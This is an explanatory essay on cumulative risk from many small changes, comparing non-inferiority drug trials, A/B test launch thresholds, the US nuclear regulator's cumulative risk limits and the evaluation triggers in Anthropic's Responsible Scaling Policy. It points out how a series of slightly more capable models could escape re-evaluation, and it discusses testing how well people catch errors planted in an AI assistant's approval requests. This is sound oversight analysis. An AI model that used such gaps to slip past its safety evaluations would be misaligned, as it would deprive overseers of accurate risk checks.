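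Margins don't prevent the decline, because they allow a small loss at every step. According to *Choice of Non-Inferiority (NI) Margins Does Not Protect against Degradation*, regulators typically aim in their guidelines for a new drug to preserve at least half the effect of the drug it is compared with. If three drugs in a row each preserved half, the last would have an eighth of the original effect. Researchers may also choose wide margins to avoid the cost of a huge trial. *Non-efficacy benefits and non-inferiority margins* reports that many trials of heart stents and valves used relative margins above 1.5. If a relative margin of 1.5 lets the rate of bad outcomes rise by half, three generations of devices, each tested only against the one before, could more than triple it.

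A poorly run trial makes biocreep more likely. If 10% of participants switch to the other treatment, the chance of accepting an inferior drug can rise from 2.5% to 8–10%, according to *Non-adherence in non-inferiority trials*. Switching makes the two groups more alike, which helps a drug pass. In A/B tests, users who never open a new feature have a similar effect. If the software fails to record complaints in either group, the feature may pass because the test can't detect any difference.

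The usual remedy is a fixed reference. *Efficient Delivery of Investigational Antibacterial Agents via Sustainable Clinical Trial Networks* proposes that a network of hospitals compare every new antibiotic with the same high-quality drug. *A victim of its own progress* recommends basing the margin for migraine drugs partly on the original placebo-controlled trials, not only on the latest comparison between two drugs.

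The European Medicines Agency suggests including a placebo group where possible, as *Through the looking glass* explains, but this is often unethical if an existing treatment is known to save lives. In software, the equivalent fixed reference is a holdout group. Companies face a milder version of the same dilemma when they withhold improvements from that group.

### How the US nuclear regulator limits added risk

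A nuclear power plant also changes one step at a time, and its operator can't wait for accidents to find out whether the changes were safe. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) therefore relies on calculated risks. *An Approach for Using Probabilistic Risk Assessment in Risk-Informed Decisions* (2018), the NRC's Regulatory Guide 1.174, covers changes to the conditions of a plant's licence. The operator uses a model of possible accidents to calculate how often the reactor core would be damaged with and without the change.

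| Increase in the yearly chance of core damage | How the NRC treats the request |
|---|---|
| Less than 1 in 1 million | Considers it even without a calculated total |
| Between 1 in 1 million and 1 in 100,000 | Considers it only if the total is below 1 in 10,000 |
| More than 1 in 100,000 | Does not normally consider it |

For accidents that release a lot of radioactivity early, all these limits are ten times lower.

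The limit on single changes would not be enough, because a hundred changes that each added just under 1 in 1 million would together use up almost all of the 1 in 10,000. The NRC therefore asks that decisions "track and consider the cumulative effect" of changes. The risk model must also include all earlier changes, so every request starts from the plant's actual total risk. If there are signs that this total is well above 1 in 10,000, the NRC expects the operator to look for ways to reduce it, even for the smallest increases.

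A nuclear plant operator can combine several changes in one request, so that improvements offset added risks. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) then reviews both the individual changes and the total, and it doesn't accept a higher risk from likely events in exchange for a lower risk from unlikely ones. A company could apply the same principle to an AI assistant by not letting fewer typing errors offset more mistaken payments.

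The NRC treats its limits as approximate, partly because risk models leave out effects that can't be calculated, such as how a badly run organisation affects safety. The NRC therefore also requires monitoring after the change and several independent layers of protection. Risk models for AI assistants would have larger gaps because the products are newer and change more often.

### Does Anthropic's safety policy count small steps?

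AI companies' safety policies also have to account for small changes, because a series of modest updates can make a model much more capable. Early versions of Anthropic's policy called for a new assessment once improvements had accumulated, even without a large jump in capability. The interval between evaluations was initially three months, and Anthropic extended it to six in October 2024 to avoid rushed evaluations. A time limit like this doesn't cap how much a model can change between checks.

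The first version also mentioned a safety buffer meant to cover a sixfold increase in scale between evaluations. Anthropic later conceded that it couldn't confidently predict such a buffer with its methods.

Version 3 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, in force since February 24, 2026, is a complete rewrite built around Risk Reports on all publicly deployed models. Under version 3.4 (2026), which took effect on July 8, the company publishes a report every three to six months. Between reports, it must publish a separate analysis if it releases a model significantly more capable than every model whose risks it has already analysed in public. The policy's timing rules have no trigger for accumulated small improvements.

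The comparison with earlier models can still catch some of them. Suppose Anthropic analyses model A and then releases B, C and D, each slightly more capable than the last. If it hasn't analysed B and C, it must compare D with A, so the comparison includes all three increases in capability. But the policy also accepts an analysis in a system card, the safety document that accompanies a new model. If B and C have such analyses, D only has to be compared with C, and the difference may be too small to count as significant. The model used for comparison then changes with every release, as it does in biocreep. The next Risk Report would still cover all the deployed models together.

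The trigger also depends on what the model can do, so giving an existing model access to payments would not set it off. Risk Reports must explain how changes to Anthropic's safeguards affect the overall risk. But the policy concerns catastrophic risks, not lost files or mistaken payments, and unlike the NRC's guide, it sets no numerical limit on total risk. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, from the research organisation GovAI, says the reports are valuable for transparency but still rely largely on self-reporting.

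### The case for looser rules

Strict rules also block good features. With 100,000 users per group and a margin of 0.05 points, only 30 of 100 harmless features would pass the non-inferiority test, compared with 95 under the rule that blocks only significant harm. If each of these features raised sales by 0.1%, choosing the non-inferiority test would cost the company about 6.5% of its sales. The test would also block about half of the features that lower the complaint rate by 0.02 points.

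Some researchers think companies are already too strict about which features they launch. Sudijono and colleagues calculate which launch rule brings the largest total gain on a success metric. If true effects average zero and launching costs nothing, the best rule is to launch every feature with a positive estimate, however small, which means using a one-sided p-value threshold of 0.5 instead of the usual 0.05. A feature with a positive estimate is more likely to help than to harm, and under these assumptions, rejecting a good feature reduces the total gain as much as launching an equally bad one.

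If the average feature is slightly harmful, a feature should launch only if its estimated effect is at least −μs/τ² standard errors above zero, where μ and τ are the average and standard deviation of the true effects and s is the standard error. For example, if μ is −0.1τ and s is 2τ, the threshold is only 0.2 standard errors, or a p-value of 0.42. Sudijono and colleagues also recommend running many more tests with fewer users each, which would lead to even more slightly harmful launches.

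*A Decision Theoretic Approach to A/B Testing* (2017) reaches a similar conclusion using data from eBay. For a feature tested only once, the best threshold was a p-value of 0.45. But teams often revise a feature and test it again, which gives it more chances to pass by luck. Dividing 0.45 by nine to allow for nine attempts gives the conventional 0.05, which would be strict enough for 99% of the features eBay tested. So a loose threshold is safe only if the company limits retesting or adjusts for it.

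Chou and colleagues, citing a 2024 paper by Kohavi and Chen, note that stricter thresholds may suit companies for which a false success is harmful. They suggest that companies choose by comparing thresholds on their own past tests.

### When the argument applies to severe harm

The argument for looser rules is strongest when harm is common, reversible, and can be offset by benefits. For example, if launches make a page slightly slower, the company can launch freely, track the total slowdown with a holdout, and repair the page if it gets too slow.

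A lenient p-value threshold works less well if a loss matters more than an equal gain. Sudijono and colleagues' method accounts for this by giving losses extra weight. Suppose a loss counts ten times as much as an equal gain and true effects average zero with standard deviation τ. If the standard error equals τ, the best threshold falls from 0.5 to about 0.10. If the standard error is twice τ, the best threshold is about 0.02, stricter than the usual 0.05. The same theory can therefore justify a strict rule when the possible harm is serious and the tests are noisy.

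The average effect also matters. In the running example, every feature adds the same harm, so τ is zero and the threshold −μs/τ² is infinite. No single test result, however good, should convince the company that a feature is harmless. The company should assume that each feature adds 20 complaints per 100,000 users and launch only those whose benefits outweigh that harm.

For rare failures, changing the threshold hardly helps. Suppose a failure affects 1 user in 100,000 and the company allows 100 launches combined to at most double that rate. If each launch gets an equal share of the limit, each test would need about 12 billion users per group. In any realistic test, the company would launch almost every feature under the rule against significant harm and almost none under the non-inferiority rule. Blocking everything isn't necessarily safe, because some autonomy features, such as Anthropic's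 automatic check, may reduce risk.

Planted errors let a company set a limit for each launch. If the risks multiply and the total may at most double over ten launches, each launch can raise the risk by about 7%. An ordinary A/B test could hardly detect such a small rise in a rare failure. But if people overlook half of the planted errors, about 2,500 testers per group would be enough to show that a new feature raises the share they overlook by less than 7%. That is feasible, since the study of Claude Code's approval requests had 1,053 testers. The company would have to keep comparing new versions with the original, because comparing each version only with the last would let the risk build up again. It would also have to check that real users are as careful as the testers.
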